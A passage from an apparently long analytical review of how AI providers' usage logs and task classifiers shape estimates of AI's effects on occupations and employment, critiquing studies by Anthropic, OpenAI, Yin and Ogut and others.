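Some of the data support Anthropic's explanation. Computing's share of API traffic has grown since August 2025, and the API's ten most common tasks rose from 28 percent of traffic in August to 33 percent in February. The evidence that computing's share fell on Claude.ai is less clear. Anthropic's headline figures for that share are 34 percent in November and 35 percent in February, so computing as a whole didn't shrink on Claude.ai while the top-ten share there fell.

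Anthropic's figures for the longer trend are also hard to reconcile. It reports that computing's share of Claude.ai use has fallen by 18 percent since August, which implies a starting share of about 43 percent. But in its January report, Anthropic gave the peak as 40 percent, in March 2025. The figures must rest on different samples or definitions, so they can't establish how much coding moved out of the chat app.

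The top-ten share could also have fallen without any coding moving elsewhere. Coursework shrank, and a wave of new sign-ups around February brought more casual users with questions about sports and home maintenance. Adding such questions lowers the share of every other task, even if the number of coding conversations stays the same. Anthropic's sample contains a million Claude.ai conversations regardless of total traffic, so the shares can't show whether the number of coding conversations rose or fell.

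To measure how much coding moved from chat to Claude Code, Anthropic would need to follow the same users across its products and count sessions or hours consistently. Those data still wouldn't show how much coding had moved to OpenAI's Codex or another rival.

### How to isolate capability

Demirer and colleagues write that the ideal experiment would randomly give some users access to a new model and withhold it from others. A provider could do this inside its own app by randomly assigning people different default models, keeping the price, design and refusal rules the same, and comparing the tasks they bring over the following months. Any lasting difference would come from the models. A few days would not be enough, because people need time to discover what a model does well.

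Such an experiment still couldn't show whether additional tasks came from rival assistants or were new uses of AI, unless participants also reported what they did with other assistants and without AI. Researchers could then see whether someone with the better coding model had stopped using another tool or had started using AI for code they used to write by hand.

Unannounced models offer a rougher test. Before OpenAI released GPT-4.1, OpenRouter offered it under the name Optimus Alpha, and people used it a good deal in the two big coding apps. They couldn't have chosen it for OpenAI's reputation unless they had guessed who made it. But the model was free, so a fair test of whether its abilities shaped the tasks it received would compare those tasks with the ones other free models received on OpenRouter over the same weeks.

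## How much of the disagreement comes from classification rather than from who is observed?

Two logs can give different results even if they record the same work, because a classifier has to infer what each chat was for. Many O*NET tasks combine a basic activity, such as writing or analysing data, with the purpose it serves in a particular occupation. A chat usually shows the activity but often leaves out the purpose and the user's job. Bick and colleagues argue that classifiers therefore put too many chats under a few generic tasks, and that this is a central reason the logs differ from their survey of workers.

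Their example is an economics professor who asks AI to help analyse data for a research project. By O*NET's logic, the chat belongs under "Research topics in area of expertise", one of the ten most important activities it lists for economics professors, which covers everything from brainstorming to cleaning data. But if the professor pastes in a table and asks which variables move together, a classifier may well label the chat "Analyze data to identify trends, relationships, or patterns", which O*NET doesn't list for economics professors. That label describes the chat accurately, but anyone who uses it to infer the user's occupation will get the wrong one.

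Editing seems to raise the same problem on a much larger scale. "Edit written materials or documents" accounts for 15.1 percent of ChatGPT use, but only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists it. Far more workers than that edit documents, but O*NET includes most of their editing in larger tasks, such as preparing reports or drafting legal documents. When a conversation contains only a paragraph and a request to tighten it, a classifier can't identify the larger task.

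The survey errs in the opposite direction. It shows respondents only tasks that O*NET lists for their own occupation, so a lawyer who edits a contract with AI may have to report it as drafting. The survey's figure for editing, 0.1 percent of AI-assisted tasks, is therefore no better a measure of how much editing people do with AI. When earlier waves of the survey asked about basic activities instead, writing was the most common use of AI at work. This is consistent with ChatGPT's log, so the two sources can give similar results for activities even when their results for O*NET tasks differ.

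### A few activities account for most of the gap

To find where each log departs from the survey, Bick and colleagues squared the difference between the two shares for each of the 332 intermediate work activities and added up the squares. For ChatGPT, the total is 446. Editing accounts for about half of that, because ChatGPT's share for editing is 15 percentage points above the survey's, and 15 squared is 225.

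| Log | Activity with the largest gap | Share in log | Share in survey | Part of squared disagreement | Ten largest gaps combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Edit written materials or documents | 15.1% | 0.1% | 50.3% | 86.6% |
| Claude | Design computer or information systems or applications | 16.7% | 2.0% | 60.9% | 86.7% |
| Copilot | Gather information from physical or electronic sources | 23.2% | 0.5% | 63.5% | 93.2% |

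Because the calculation squares each gap, one gap of 15 points counts as much as 225 gaps of 1 point. The leading activities would account for less of the disagreement if the calculation used absolute differences.

The five largest gaps make up 87 percent of the squared disagreement among activities with a higher share in ChatGPT's log than in the survey, but only 55 percent among those with a lower share. Claude's and Copilot's logs show a similar pattern. This would happen if chats that belonged to hundreds of more specific tasks were put under a few generic labels.

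But selection could produce the same pattern. If programmers favored Claude, one or two coding activities would take up much more of its log, and the shares of all the others would shrink a little. The calculation shows where the disagreement is but not what causes it, so the 50 to 64 percent can't be taken as the part due to misclassification.

### From tasks back to occupations

Generic labels cause more trouble when researchers convert task shares into occupation shares. Suppose a log contains 1,000 chats about editing, 100 from professional editors and 900 from lawyers, teachers and managers polishing their own documents. If the classifier labels them all as editing, and O*NET lists that task only for editors, researchers would credit editors with all 1,000 chats, ten times the actual number, and the other occupations with none. Editors belong to the arts and media group, so errors like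 this may help explain why that group is so over-represented in Claude's log.

Some O*NET tasks have the same wording in several occupations. Handa and colleagues divide the conversations about such a task equally among those occupations, regardless of how many people work in each. If an occupation with 10,000 workers shares a task with one with a million, each receives half of the conversations. The smaller occupation then appears to use AI for that task 100 times as much per worker.

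Anthropic and OpenAI have both compared task labels with the occupations that users report. In Anthropic's linked survey of about 9,700 Claude users, managers were 23 percent of respondents, but management tasks were only 4 percent of sessions. If managers were also 23 percent of all users and used Claude as often as everyone else, at most about one in six of their sessions could be labeled as management, even if no one else had management sessions. If managers were only 10 percent of users but more likely than others to answer the survey, the maximum would be 40 percent.

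Anthropic thinks managers use Claude for other tasks, and notes that many respondents named judgment and management as abilities AI lacks. But some management work could also be classified as something else. A manager who asks Claude to summarise sales figures before setting a budget is managing, but the chat looks like data analysis. Directing an organisation's operations is the largest AI-assisted task in Bick and colleagues' survey, at 4.1 percent, yet it accounts for 0.2 percent of Claude's log and rounds to zero in ChatGPT's and Copilot's. Some of that work is probably in the logs under other labels, although the task's title is so broad that survey respondents could tick it for almost anything.

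About 30 percent of respondents had computer and mathematical jobs, close to computing's share of Claude use. This similarity doesn't show that the labels identify programmers correctly, because coding by people in other jobs could offset programmers' use of Claude for other tasks.

Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users, but the users decided whether to answer, and the linked sample leaves out light users. The survey therefore can't establish what fraction of all Claude users are managers.

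OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, from July 2026, tests more directly whether a sender's occupation can be inferred from the task, because it includes each sender's stated occupation. It found that 21.8 percent of messages concerned the sender's own occupation, 16.8 percent concerned another occupation, and 61.5 percent were generic. Among the occupation-specific messages, 56.5 percent matched the sender's occupation. The match was much worse in some groups, with 77 percent of occupation-specific messages from customer experience staff and 75 percent of those from designers concerning other occupations.

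These figures depend on how OpenAI defines its categories. It calls an activity generic if it resembles the traditional work of most of the occupation groups in the study. Its economists also changed some classifications by hand. For example, they counted editing as generic, which avoids attributing everybody's editing to editors. An activity counts as part of the sender's occupation if O*NET links it to that occupation, or if its similarity in meaning to a linked activity is at least 0.80, where 1 is identical. A lower cut-off would have moved messages from "another occupation" to "own occupation".

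Mislabelled messages can also look like work from another occupation. Of the marketers' messages that OpenAI associated with customer experience, 70.8 percent had the label "Discuss goods or services information with customers or patrons". Some of those marketers may have been answering customers, while others may have been writing ordinary product copy that the classifier mislabelled. OpenAI gives no accuracy figure for this classifier, so the 16.8 percent combines real work from other occupations with an unknown amount of error.

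The study covers US users who gave a department or role when they signed up for ChatGPT Business and fit into one of eight office-based groups, such as finance, legal and sales. It has no groups for nurses, teachers or drivers. The messages come from these users' individual accounts, and heavy users count more. OpenAI cautions against applying the results to the whole US workforce or to ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI also dropped messages about specialised tasks outside the eight groups, such as healthcare, so work outside the sender's occupation probably looks less common than it is.

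*How Organizations Use AI* (2026) links ChatGPT Enterprise usage to job titles from administrative records, so researchers can measure use by occupation without inferring jobs from chats. They still need a classifier to identify the tasks, and users without a usable job title remain unclassified.

### Messages, conversations and labels

Whether a classifier labels single messages or whole conversations affects how much context it has. When OpenAI classifies a message, it includes up to nine or ten earlier messages as context. If a lawyer describes a case at the start of a long conversation and later asks for a shorter paragraph, the classifier may no longer have the description that shows what the paragraph is for. A classifier that reads the whole conversation has the description, but if it can give only one label, that label will leave out the lawyer's other requests.

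Counting people instead of conversations seems to matter less. When Handa and colleagues counted accounts rather than conversations for each task, the mix of occupations barely changed. They didn't test counting messages.

The number of labels allowed per conversation can greatly change the measured share of each use. Suppose 60 of 100 conversations ask for code and written instructions for using it, while 40 ask only for writing. If each conversation gets one label for its main task, coding makes up 60 percent of use. If each conversation is divided equally among its tasks, coding makes up 30 percent and writing 70 percent. Handa and colleagues found similar results when they allowed up to three labels, so the effect may be small for Claude. It could be larger for Copilot, because the average consumer conversation matches about three activities on the user's side alone.

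*AI in the Enterprise* (2026) applies almost the same procedure to M365 Copilot Chat, Microsoft's workplace chatbot, and finds only 1.68 activities per conversation on the user's side. A typical activity therefore counts as more than half of a conversation in the workplace data and about a third in the consumer data.

Researchers outside the big companies face the same choices. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) finds the three O*NET tasks closest in meaning to a summary of each chat. A second model then keeps any task for which "the core skill or activity overlaps". This rule allows several labels per chat, but it matches tasks by activity rather than purpose, so it could still assign the professor's chat to data analysis tasks from other occupations.

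The companies also label chats with different models. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) lists Claude for Anthropic's study, GPT-4o for Microsoft's and GPT-5 mini for OpenAI's. Even with identical instructions, these models might label the same chat differently. Researchers could measure the effect by running one public collection of chats through all three pipelines.

### How well do the classifiers work?

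How much of the disagreement seems to come from classification depends heavily on how the classifier is tested. In some tests, reviewers see the classifier's label and decide whether it is acceptable, while in blind tests they choose their own label before seeing the classifier's. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) used a blind test to study MCP tools, which let AI agents work with other software. Google's researchers also had a model write artificial chats about known tasks, then checked whether the classifier identified those tasks.

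| Study | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Handa and colleagues | Reviewers judged task labels on 150 conversations | 86% acceptable |
| Iscenko and colleagues | Three annotators judged task labels on 120 clusters | 85.8% reasonable |
| Iscenko and colleagues | Classifier had to recover the known task behind artificial chats | 22.6% for exact task, 42.5% for occupation, 71.6% for major group |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | Three annotators and the classifier labelled user goals in 100 conversations | Kappa of 0.35 to 0.44 between classifier and annotators, 0.41 to 0.58 between annotators |
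| *How are AI agents used?* | Annotators chose the broadest task category without seeing the model's choice | 74% agreement for tools, 78% for servers that offer them |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Tomlinson and colleagues' classifier agreed with people only slightly less than the people agreed with one another, so much of the difficulty comes from the categories rather than the model.

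Reviewers approve most labels because several can fit the same chat. Anyone who saw the label "analyze data" on the professor's request would probably accept it. A blind test is stricter, but it wouldn't catch this mistake either if the reviewers see only the text the classifier saw. They don't know that the user is an economics professor, so they may also choose the wrong task.

Google's artificial chats come closer to testing the problem that Bick and colleagues describe, because the researchers know which occupation and task each chat came from. Iscenko and colleagues had Gemini write 16,050 work-related chats, including short fragments and messy attachments. The classifier identified the exact task for 22.6 percent of them, which is over 4,000 times better than picking one of 18,797 tasks at random but still wrong for most chats. Accuracy on real chats could be lower, because Gemini's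 own writing may be easier for it to classify, or higher, because some of the chats it wrote may fit another task better than the one they started from.

The errors tend to be between similar occupations. Google's classifier confused management with business and finance two to three times as often as the size of the groups would predict. Iscenko and colleagues think such errors are unlikely to distort the overall picture much. That is reasonable for broadly comparing office work with manual work, but less reassuring for a question about managers. Human records of occupations also contain errors. In a 1983 study that Iscenko and colleagues cite, 17 percent of US survey respondents and their employers disagreed about the worker's broad occupation.

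### How much could selection explain?

A provider's share of all AI use limits how much selection can inflate a task's share of its log. No provider can handle more than all the uses for a task, so if a provider handles half of all AI use, a task's share of its log can be at most twice the task's share of all AI use. If ChatGPT handles about 58 percent of AI use, in line with Zou's survey, the limit is about 1.7 times.

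In the worker survey, editing makes up 0.1 percent of AI-assisted tasks. Selection could raise that share to only about 0.2 percent in ChatGPT's log, far below the 15.1 percent reported there. Even if the published ChatGPT data covered just a twentieth of all AI use, the limit would be about 2 percent. Nearly all of the gap must therefore come from how the two sources define and label editing, how many messages an edit takes, or other differences in what they count.

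Selection could explain much more of Claude's largest gap, which is in system design. By Zou's figures, selection could inflate coding's share of Claude's log almost fivefold. If it inflated system design's share equally, the worker survey's 2.0 percent would become about 9.4 percent, which is about halfway to Claude's 16.7 percent. This estimate is rough because it treats system design like coding, assumes that everyone uses AI equally often and combines data from different years.

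Bing Copilot is harder to judge because its share of all AI use is unknown. If that share were 1 percent, selection alone could explain its log only if Copilot handled 46 percent of all AI-assisted information gathering. That seems too high even for a chatbot inside a search engine, so labelling probably matters there too.

Yin and Ogut base their argument for selection on the contrast between Claude's consumer and enterprise channels. Both channels share the same classifier. They argue that if it assigns too many chats to generic tasks, it should do so to a similar extent in each channel, so the contrast must come from who uses each channel.

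The same classifier can make different errors on different kinds of text. Suppose a provider's chat app and its API each handle 50 requests for help drafting contracts and 50 for help with code. In the chat app, people usually explain that they are drafting a contract, and the classifier mislabels only 10 of those 50 requests as editing. The API requests contain just a clause and an instruction to shorten it, and the classifier mislabels 40. Editing then makes up 10 percent of the chat log and 40 percent of the API log, although the work is identical.

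There are reasons to think that something like this happens. Claude Code's API records are fragments of longer sessions, and in Google's data, API requests have no identifier that connects them to a longer conversation. Anthropic's original accuracy test can't settle the matter, because Handa and colleagues used only Claude.ai conversations on which users had left feedback, and none from the API. Microsoft's procedure found about half as many user activities per conversation in its workplace chatbot as in its consumer one, which shows how much one classifier's output can vary between channels. (Workplace conversations may, of course, really involve fewer activities.)

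Even so, classification is unlikely to explain the whole difference between Claude's channels. If computing's true share were 32 percent in both, the classifier would have to mislabel about 29 percent of the other API requests as computing to reach the 52 percent that Yin and Ogut report for the enterprise channel. That is a high error rate for a kind of work that is fairly easy to recognise. Elsewhere in their analysis, Yin and Ogut say classification error may be part of what remains after they adjust for occupations.

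Other evidence of selection doesn't depend on O*NET labels. Zou's survey and OpenRouter's traffic data both show that people choose different companies' models for different kinds of work. Classification errors may change the size of the differences on OpenRouter, but they can't plausibly have created them.

Bick and colleagues accept that differences between user populations may contribute to the disagreement, but say they can't quantify how much. OpenAI could measure part of the classification error by using the data behind *Work at the Frontier* to classify the same messages twice, once from the text alone and once with the sender's stated occupation included, and counting how many labels change. Selection couldn't explain the changes, since the users and messages would be the same both times.

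## What happens when one provider's logs are used to estimate effects on jobs?

To find out whether AI is putting people out of work, economists usually give each occupation an exposure score and compare employment in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) points out that scores based only on what AI could do ignore the economic, legal and social factors that determine how soon people use it. Usage logs help fill that gap, but they reflect one provider's mix of users, which affects the scores and therefore the estimated effect on jobs.

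### Anthropic's observed exposure score

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) built Anthropic's "observed exposure" score from O*NET, Claude's logs and older task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Those ratings give a task 1 if a language model alone could double the speed of doing it, 0.5 if that would take extra software, and 0 otherwise. A task counts as covered if its rating is above zero and the logs show enough work-related use of Claude for it. Automated use gets full weight and augmentative use gets half. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time workers spend on each.

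Suppose an occupation spends 40 percent of its time on a task that people automate with Claude, 30 percent on one they do with Claude, and 30 percent on one that hardly appears in the logs. Its score is 40 + 30/2 + 0 = 55 percent. Computer programmers have the highest actual score, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives. About 30 percent of workers are in occupations that score zero, such as cooks and dishwashers.

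Massenkoff and McCrory compared unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers and among workers with zero exposure. The gap has barely changed since ChatGPT's release, although their method would probably miss a change of much less than 1 percentage point. They also found that workers aged 22 to 25 had become 14 percent less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation, but this result is only just statistically significant.

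As with Copilot's score, a task that people mostly do with another company's chatbot can fall below the usage threshold and count as zero. Massenkoff and McCrory report that the ranking of occupations hardly changes when they vary their other choices, such as how much weight to give augmentative use. That is reassuring about those choices, but all the versions use Claude's logs. They say the method could easily include other usage data.

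### A model of the error

Yin and Ogut set out to show what the choice of provider does to such estimates. They model an occupation's score as:

*score = representation ratio × true exposure + task selection + noise*

True exposure is the share of the occupation's work that AI could do or help with at comparable quality. The representation ratio is again the occupation's share of conversations divided by its share of employment. Task selection is the error that arises when the mix of tasks workers bring to the provider differs from the mix in their workday.

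Suppose programmers have a true exposure of 0.6 and a ratio of 9.5, while kitchen staff have a true exposure of 0.1 and a ratio of 0.08. If we ignore the other two terms, their scores are 5.7 and 0.008. The programmers' score is more than 700 times the kitchen staff's, although their true exposure is only six times as high.

Random error in a score behaves differently. It blurs the differences between occupations, which pulls the estimated effect on jobs towards zero, and it shrinks as the provider logs more conversations. In Yin and Ogut's model, the error depends on exposure itself, because the occupations where AI is most useful also tend to be over-represented. With many observations, the estimate approaches:

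*true effect × λκ ÷ (λ²κ + 1)*

Here λ is how much the score rises when true exposure rises by one unit, and κ is the variance of true exposure divided by the variance of the part of the score unrelated to it. When λ is 1, the formula is the usual one for random error. If κ is 16, the estimate is 94 percent of the true effect when λ is 1, 49 percent when λ is 2, and 160 percent when λ is 0.5. So two economists could run the same regression on the same workers and get different estimates because they used different logs.

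### Ten scores and one regression

Yin and Ogut used 13.1 million person-year records from the American Community Survey, covering wage and salary workers in 553 occupations from 2015 to 2024. They gave each worker their occupation's exposure score and compared employment before and after the end of 2022. For example, if employment fell from 90 to 89 percent in a high-scoring occupation and rose from 80 to 80.5 percent in a low-scoring one, the high-scoring occupation would have lost 1.5 percentage points relative to the other.

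They repeated the comparison with ten scores. The table shows the change in employment, in percentage points, associated with a score one standard deviation higher. The last column comes from their appendix and leaves out the two main pandemic years.

| Exposure score | All years | Without 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Observed exposure, as published | −0.139 | −0.003 |
| Observed exposure with February 2026 usage | −0.155 | −0.001 |
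| Observed exposure, reweighted | −0.010 | −0.020 |
| Share of Claude app use, December 2024 | −0.116 | −0.017 |
| Share of Claude app use, August 2025 | −0.163 | −0.072 |
| Share of Claude app use, February 2026 | −0.222 | −0.162 |
| Share of Claude API use, August 2025 | −0.144 | −0.062 |
| Share of Claude API use, February 2026 | −0.152 | −0.061 |
| Copilot applicability score | −0.191 | −0.161 |
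| Copilot applicability score, reweighted | −0.110 | −0.036 |

Yin and Ogut's headline result is that the estimated employment effect varies by a factor of 1.9 with the source of the data. The two extremes, −0.222 and −0.116, both come from Claude's chat app, fourteen months apart, and Copilot's estimate lies between them. The factor of 1.9 covers only eight of the ten scores. An appendix table shows that with the two reweighted scores included, the largest estimate is 22 times the smallest.

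The 1.9 figure is less certain than it seems. Yin and Ogut tested whether all ten scores could share one underlying effect, and they narrowly failed to rule that out for employment. They did rule it out for wages and labour force participation, so those outcomes provide the best evidence that the source matters. For example, wages were 0.75 percent lower per standard deviation with one version of observed exposure and practically unchanged with Copilot's score.

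The regressions don't use quite the same workers either. Some scores lack a match for many occupations, so the number of records ranges from 8.6 million to 12.3 million. Part of the variation in the results may come from which occupations drop out.

### The pandemic years

Leaving out 2020 and 2021 changes the results much more than switching providers does. The estimate for observed exposure shrinks from −0.139 to −0.003, and only two of the ten estimates remain significant at the 5 percent level.

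This is probably because the pandemic hit in-person jobs hardest. Massenkoff and McCrory show that unemployment rose much more in 2020 among less exposed workers, who are more likely to have such jobs. Exposed occupations therefore did unusually well by comparison in two of the eight years in Yin and Ogut's "before" period. They lost that advantage when the other occupations recovered, which looks like a harmful effect of AI in the regression.

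Yin and Ogut write in their main text that the spread between scores is about the same without the pandemic years, at a factor of 1.8. In their appendix the factor is more than 100, because some estimates are so close to zero. By the appendix figures, the choice of log matters even more than they claim, but most of the estimates it affects can't be distinguished from zero.

A before-and-after comparison also assumes that employment in more and less exposed occupations would have moved in parallel without AI. The usual check is whether it did so in earlier years. Yin and Ogut report in one place that all seven scores they checked pass this test, and in another that six of the ten fail it. Both can't be true of the same test. The appendix tables show seven scores, of which only the reweighted observed exposure score passes. The other six fail even when the pandemic years are excluded.

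Yin and Ogut argue that their main point doesn't assume parallel trends, because if changing only the log changes the coefficient, the score can't be a fixed feature of the occupation. They are right, but this means the coefficients can't be taken as effects of AI on employment.

### Opposite signs from one company

Yin and Ogut's most striking claim is that Claude's chat app and its API give employment effects with opposite signs. This reversal appears only when they rebuild the observed exposure score separately for each channel, not when they use each occupation's simple share of conversations. That is why all ten estimates in the table are negative, including both for the API.

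| Claude usage from | App, all years | API, all years | App, without 2020 and 2021 | API, without 2020 and 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | −0.087 | +0.015 | +0.006 | −0.042 |
| November 2025 | −0.098 | +0.041 | +0.048 | −0.047 |
| February 2026 | −0.076 | +0.055 | +0.069 | +0.025 |

None of the API estimates in this table is statistically different from zero. Without the pandemic years, the signs for August and November switch places, and in February both are positive. The two channels give different estimates, but these are not reliable evidence that app usage is linked to job losses and API usage to gains.

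How an exposure score is calculated may matter as much as which provider's data it uses. Yin and Ogut picked the most exposed quarter of occupations by their share of Claude app use. Its overlap with Massenkoff and McCrory's most exposed quarter was 0.19, where 1 would mean identical groups. If the groups are equal in size, they share only about a third of their occupations, although both scores draw on Claude data. Using Copilot's score instead gave a slightly larger overlap, 0.28.

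### Rankings that move between releases

Between December 2024 and February 2026, 41.8 percent of occupations moved to a different quartile in the ranking by Claude app use, but only 4.4 percent of all occupations moved by two or more quartiles. An economist using the first release would therefore have sorted many occupations differently from one using the fifth.

Yin and Ogut attribute most of this to new products that changed who uses Claude. Between the last two releases, when Anthropic updated its model but launched no major product, 14.5 percent of occupations changed quarter. Between February and August 2025, when they say Claude Code launched, 37 percent did, but that interval was twice as long as the later one. Between the first two releases, 31 percent changed quarter, even though the releases were only about two months apart and Yin and Ogut list no product launch in that period.

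Other evidence for their explanation is weak. They write that computing's share of app use rose from 28 percent in December 2024 to 36 percent in August 2025, but their appendix gives 37 and 39 percent for those dates, and Anthropic published 37.2 percent for its first release. They also write that the employment estimate changed about four times as much across the Claude Code launch as across the later model update, but the two changes are nearly the same (0.010 and 0.008) in their release-by-release table for the observed exposure recipe.

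Some of the movement is probably noise, because many occupations have so few conversations that a handful more can lift them into another quartile. Some may come from processing, since the first two releases combine task data differently from the later ones, as Yin and Ogut note. Comparing August 2025 with February 2026 avoids that problem, and 31 percent of occupations changed quartile between those dates.

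### What reweighting does

Yin and Ogut correct each occupation's score by dividing it by the occupation's representation ratio. In their model, this leaves true exposure plus any error from task selection and noise. The correction shrinks the employment estimate by 93 percent for observed exposure, from −0.139 to −0.010, and by 42 percent for Copilot, from −0.191 to −0.110. They take the smaller change for Copilot as support for their model because they regard Copilot's users as more representative of the workforce.

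If the score is an occupation's share of conversations, dividing it by the representation ratio gives back the occupation's share of employment, as Yin and Ogut acknowledge. The reweighted score then contains no information about AI, and the occupation with the most workers is rated the most "exposed".

Observed exposure keeps some information about AI after reweighting, but large occupations with little Claude use still move to the top of the ranking. The highest-ranked occupations become customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers. The highest score is about 14 standard deviations above the mean, up from 5 before reweighting, so the new estimate probably depends heavily on what happened to a few very large occupations.

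The correction also doesn't fit the way Massenkoff and McCrory built their score. In the model, an occupation with twice as many conversations gets twice the score, but in observed exposure, extra conversations about a task have no effect once it has passed the threshold. Programmers score 75 percent because the logs cover most of their work. Dividing that by 9.5, the ratio for computing occupations, would give 8 percent, but the score was never multiplied by that ratio.

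Copilot's applicability score has the same problem, since it also uses a usage threshold. The score isn't a share of use either, so its correlation of 0.33 with employment can't show that Copilot's users resemble the workforce. The prediction that less selected providers need less correction is therefore based on only two cases, one of which has no valid measure of selection. Without the pandemic years, the prediction fails even for those two, because Copilot's estimate shrinks by 78 percent while the estimate for observed exposure is already close to zero.

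Reweighting divides by an occupation's representation ratio, which removes real differences in AI use along with the selection bias, since a ratio can be high because the occupation uses AI a lot. Yin and Ogut find that workers in occupations with higher ratios do report more AI use at work in a survey, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.39.

Yin and Ogut give the example of a $10 billion retraining fund. If the fund were divided by share of Claude conversations, computing workers would get about $3.2 billion and food preparation workers $70 million. If it were divided by share of employment, computing workers would get $340 million and food preparation workers $880 million. They call the exercise illustrative, and they are right that the first rule favours people who are already well paid, but the second rule uses no information about AI.

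### The bounds and their assumption

Yin and Ogut apply the same correction to an association Massenkoff and McCrory reported between an occupation's observed exposure and the government's forecast of its job growth from 2024 to 2034. Before reweighting, occupations one standard deviation more exposed have projected growth 0.70 percentage points lower. After reweighting, the difference is 0.38 points.

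The original and reweighted estimates are treated as the two ends of a range that contains the true relationship. For projected growth, the range is a reduction of 0.38 to 0.70 points. For actual employment, it is 0.01 to 0.14 points.

This requires task selection within occupations to bias the estimate in the same direction as selection between occupations, without reversing the order of the two estimates. They call this an ordering condition, and say in the appendix that nobody can verify it yet because there is no representative data on how workers divide their time between tasks.

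Even if the condition holds, it seems to imply that the true effect lies outside the range of the two estimates. Suppose the true reduction in projected growth is 0.20 points, selection between occupations adds 0.32, and task selection adds 0.18. The original estimate would be 0.70 and the reweighted one 0.38, as Yin and Ogut found, but the true figure would be below both. It could lie between them only if task selection lowered the estimates instead of raising them.

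Their error model has a different implication, which also contradicts the range. Because they standardise each score, λ cancels out of the formula and leaves:

*estimate per standard deviation = true effect per standard deviation × correlation between score and true exposure*

A correlation can't be more than 1, so apart from chance, every estimate should be too close to zero. The true employment effect would then be at least 0.14 points, and the drop to 0.01 would mean that the reweighted score measures exposure worse than the original did. These conclusions depend on the model's assumption that the score is unrelated to anything else that changes employment. The tests for parallel trends failed, which suggests that this assumption is false. If it is, the estimates could be wrong in either direction.

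A table in the paper also gives a second, much wider set of bounds for projected growth, from 0.38 to 1.74, but omits the signs. The 0.38 is a reduction, while the 1.74, which comes from ChatGPT data, is an increase. The range is therefore −0.38 to +1.74, which doesn't include the original estimate of −0.70. Yin and Ogut say in the text that the spread across providers is not a set of bounds.

That spread is a simple test of how much the estimate depends on the choice of score, which an economist with only one score could not run. With Copilot's score in the same regression, projected growth is 1.50 points lower per standard deviation. With the simple share of Claude app use, the estimate is 0.43 points higher in the December 2024 data and 0.68 points lower in the February 2026 data, and only the later figure is statistically significant. The ChatGPT figure deserves less weight because its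 five occupational groups are so broad.

### How other labour studies use Claude's data

The economics index EconPapers listed no citations of Yin and Ogut's paper in mid-June 2026, a few weeks after its release. But some of the best-known labour studies had already limited their reliance on logs.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment of these young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). More experienced workers show no comparable gap.

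They mainly measure exposure with the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, so the 19 percent gap doesn't depend on who uses Claude. They also check several other scores, including Copilot's. They caution that the gap isn't a causal estimate, because some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that it shrinks when they control for education.

"Canaries in the Coal Mine?" uses Claude's logs to separate occupations in which people mostly automate tasks from those in which AI mostly complements workers. The job losses among young workers are concentrated in the first group. An occupation's automation share is a fraction of its own conversations, so it is 60 percent whether 60 of 100 are automated or 6,000 of 10,000. Over-representing an occupation in the logs therefore doesn't change its share, which makes this use of the logs safer than ranking occupations by how many conversations they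 have.

Some selection remains, because people who bring an occupation's tasks to Claude may automate more or less than those who use other tools. The choice of channel also matters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues base their main results on a release that covers only the chat app, and in an appendix they repeat the analysis with later releases that combine the app with the API. API use is mostly automated, so an occupation could look more automated in the later data just because more of its use goes through the API.

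When Yin and Ogut replaced the exposure measure in the 2025 version of this study with Claude's API shares, the estimated decline for young workers shrank from 10 percent to 7.6 percent. They tested no other provider's data this way, so their result provides little evidence about how much the provider matters.

The Budget Lab at Yale mainly tracks whether the mix of occupations is changing faster than usual, on the argument that any major restructuring of work by AI would show up there. That test needs no exposure score. As Massenkoff and McCrory relate, the changes up to 2025 were unremarkable. Where the Budget Lab does sort occupations by exposure, it combines several measures. Yin and Ogut's reconstruction of that combined score puts 23 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 36 percent when they use Claude's app data from February 2026 and 23 percent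 with Copilot's score. (The Budget Lab's published figure is 16 percent, so the reconstruction is imperfect.)

Studies that measure exposure to AI with only one provider's logs are the most vulnerable to selection bias. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), published by the investment firm Apollo, measures AI adoption with Anthropic's usage data and compares wages and employment in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. In a design like this, Claude's popularity with programmers makes AI adoption in programming look unusually high. Anything else that happened to programmers after 2022, such as a slump in technology hiring, can then look like an effect of AI.

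### Non-users and displaced work

People who don't use AI don't appear in usage logs, but they can still lose work to it. A translator who has never opened a chatbot may lose clients who now use one to translate their documents. The log counts the clients' conversations as translation, but it doesn't record whether they would otherwise have paid a translator, and reweighting by employment can't recover that information.

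Displacement can also lower the exposure score of the occupation it affects. Suppose 50 customer service agents use a chatbot to draft replies, and their employer then buys an automated system from another company and keeps only 20 agents. The chatbot's provider sees usage fall by more than half, so customer service looks less exposed to AI even though 30 people have lost their jobs. If the employer had bought the system from the same provider, API traffic would have risen, but the records would still not show how many people used to do the work.

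Yin and Ogut conclude that logs are better for measuring how AI assists its users than where it replaces workers. Estimating replacement requires data on employment and on AI use among all workers. It also requires that one group adopted AI before another for some reason other than how useful it was to them.

The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, rather than from more young people leaving or losing their jobs. Someone who never gets a first job as a programmer has no work tasks to bring to a chatbot, so the missing job doesn't show up in any provider's logs.

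## What do surveys of workers add, and where do they err?

Researchers who survey workers can reach people who have never used a chatbot. They can also ask about each person's job and their use of AI from any company, which a provider's logs rarely show. But they have to rely on what people notice, remember and choose to report.

### How the Real-Time Population Survey works

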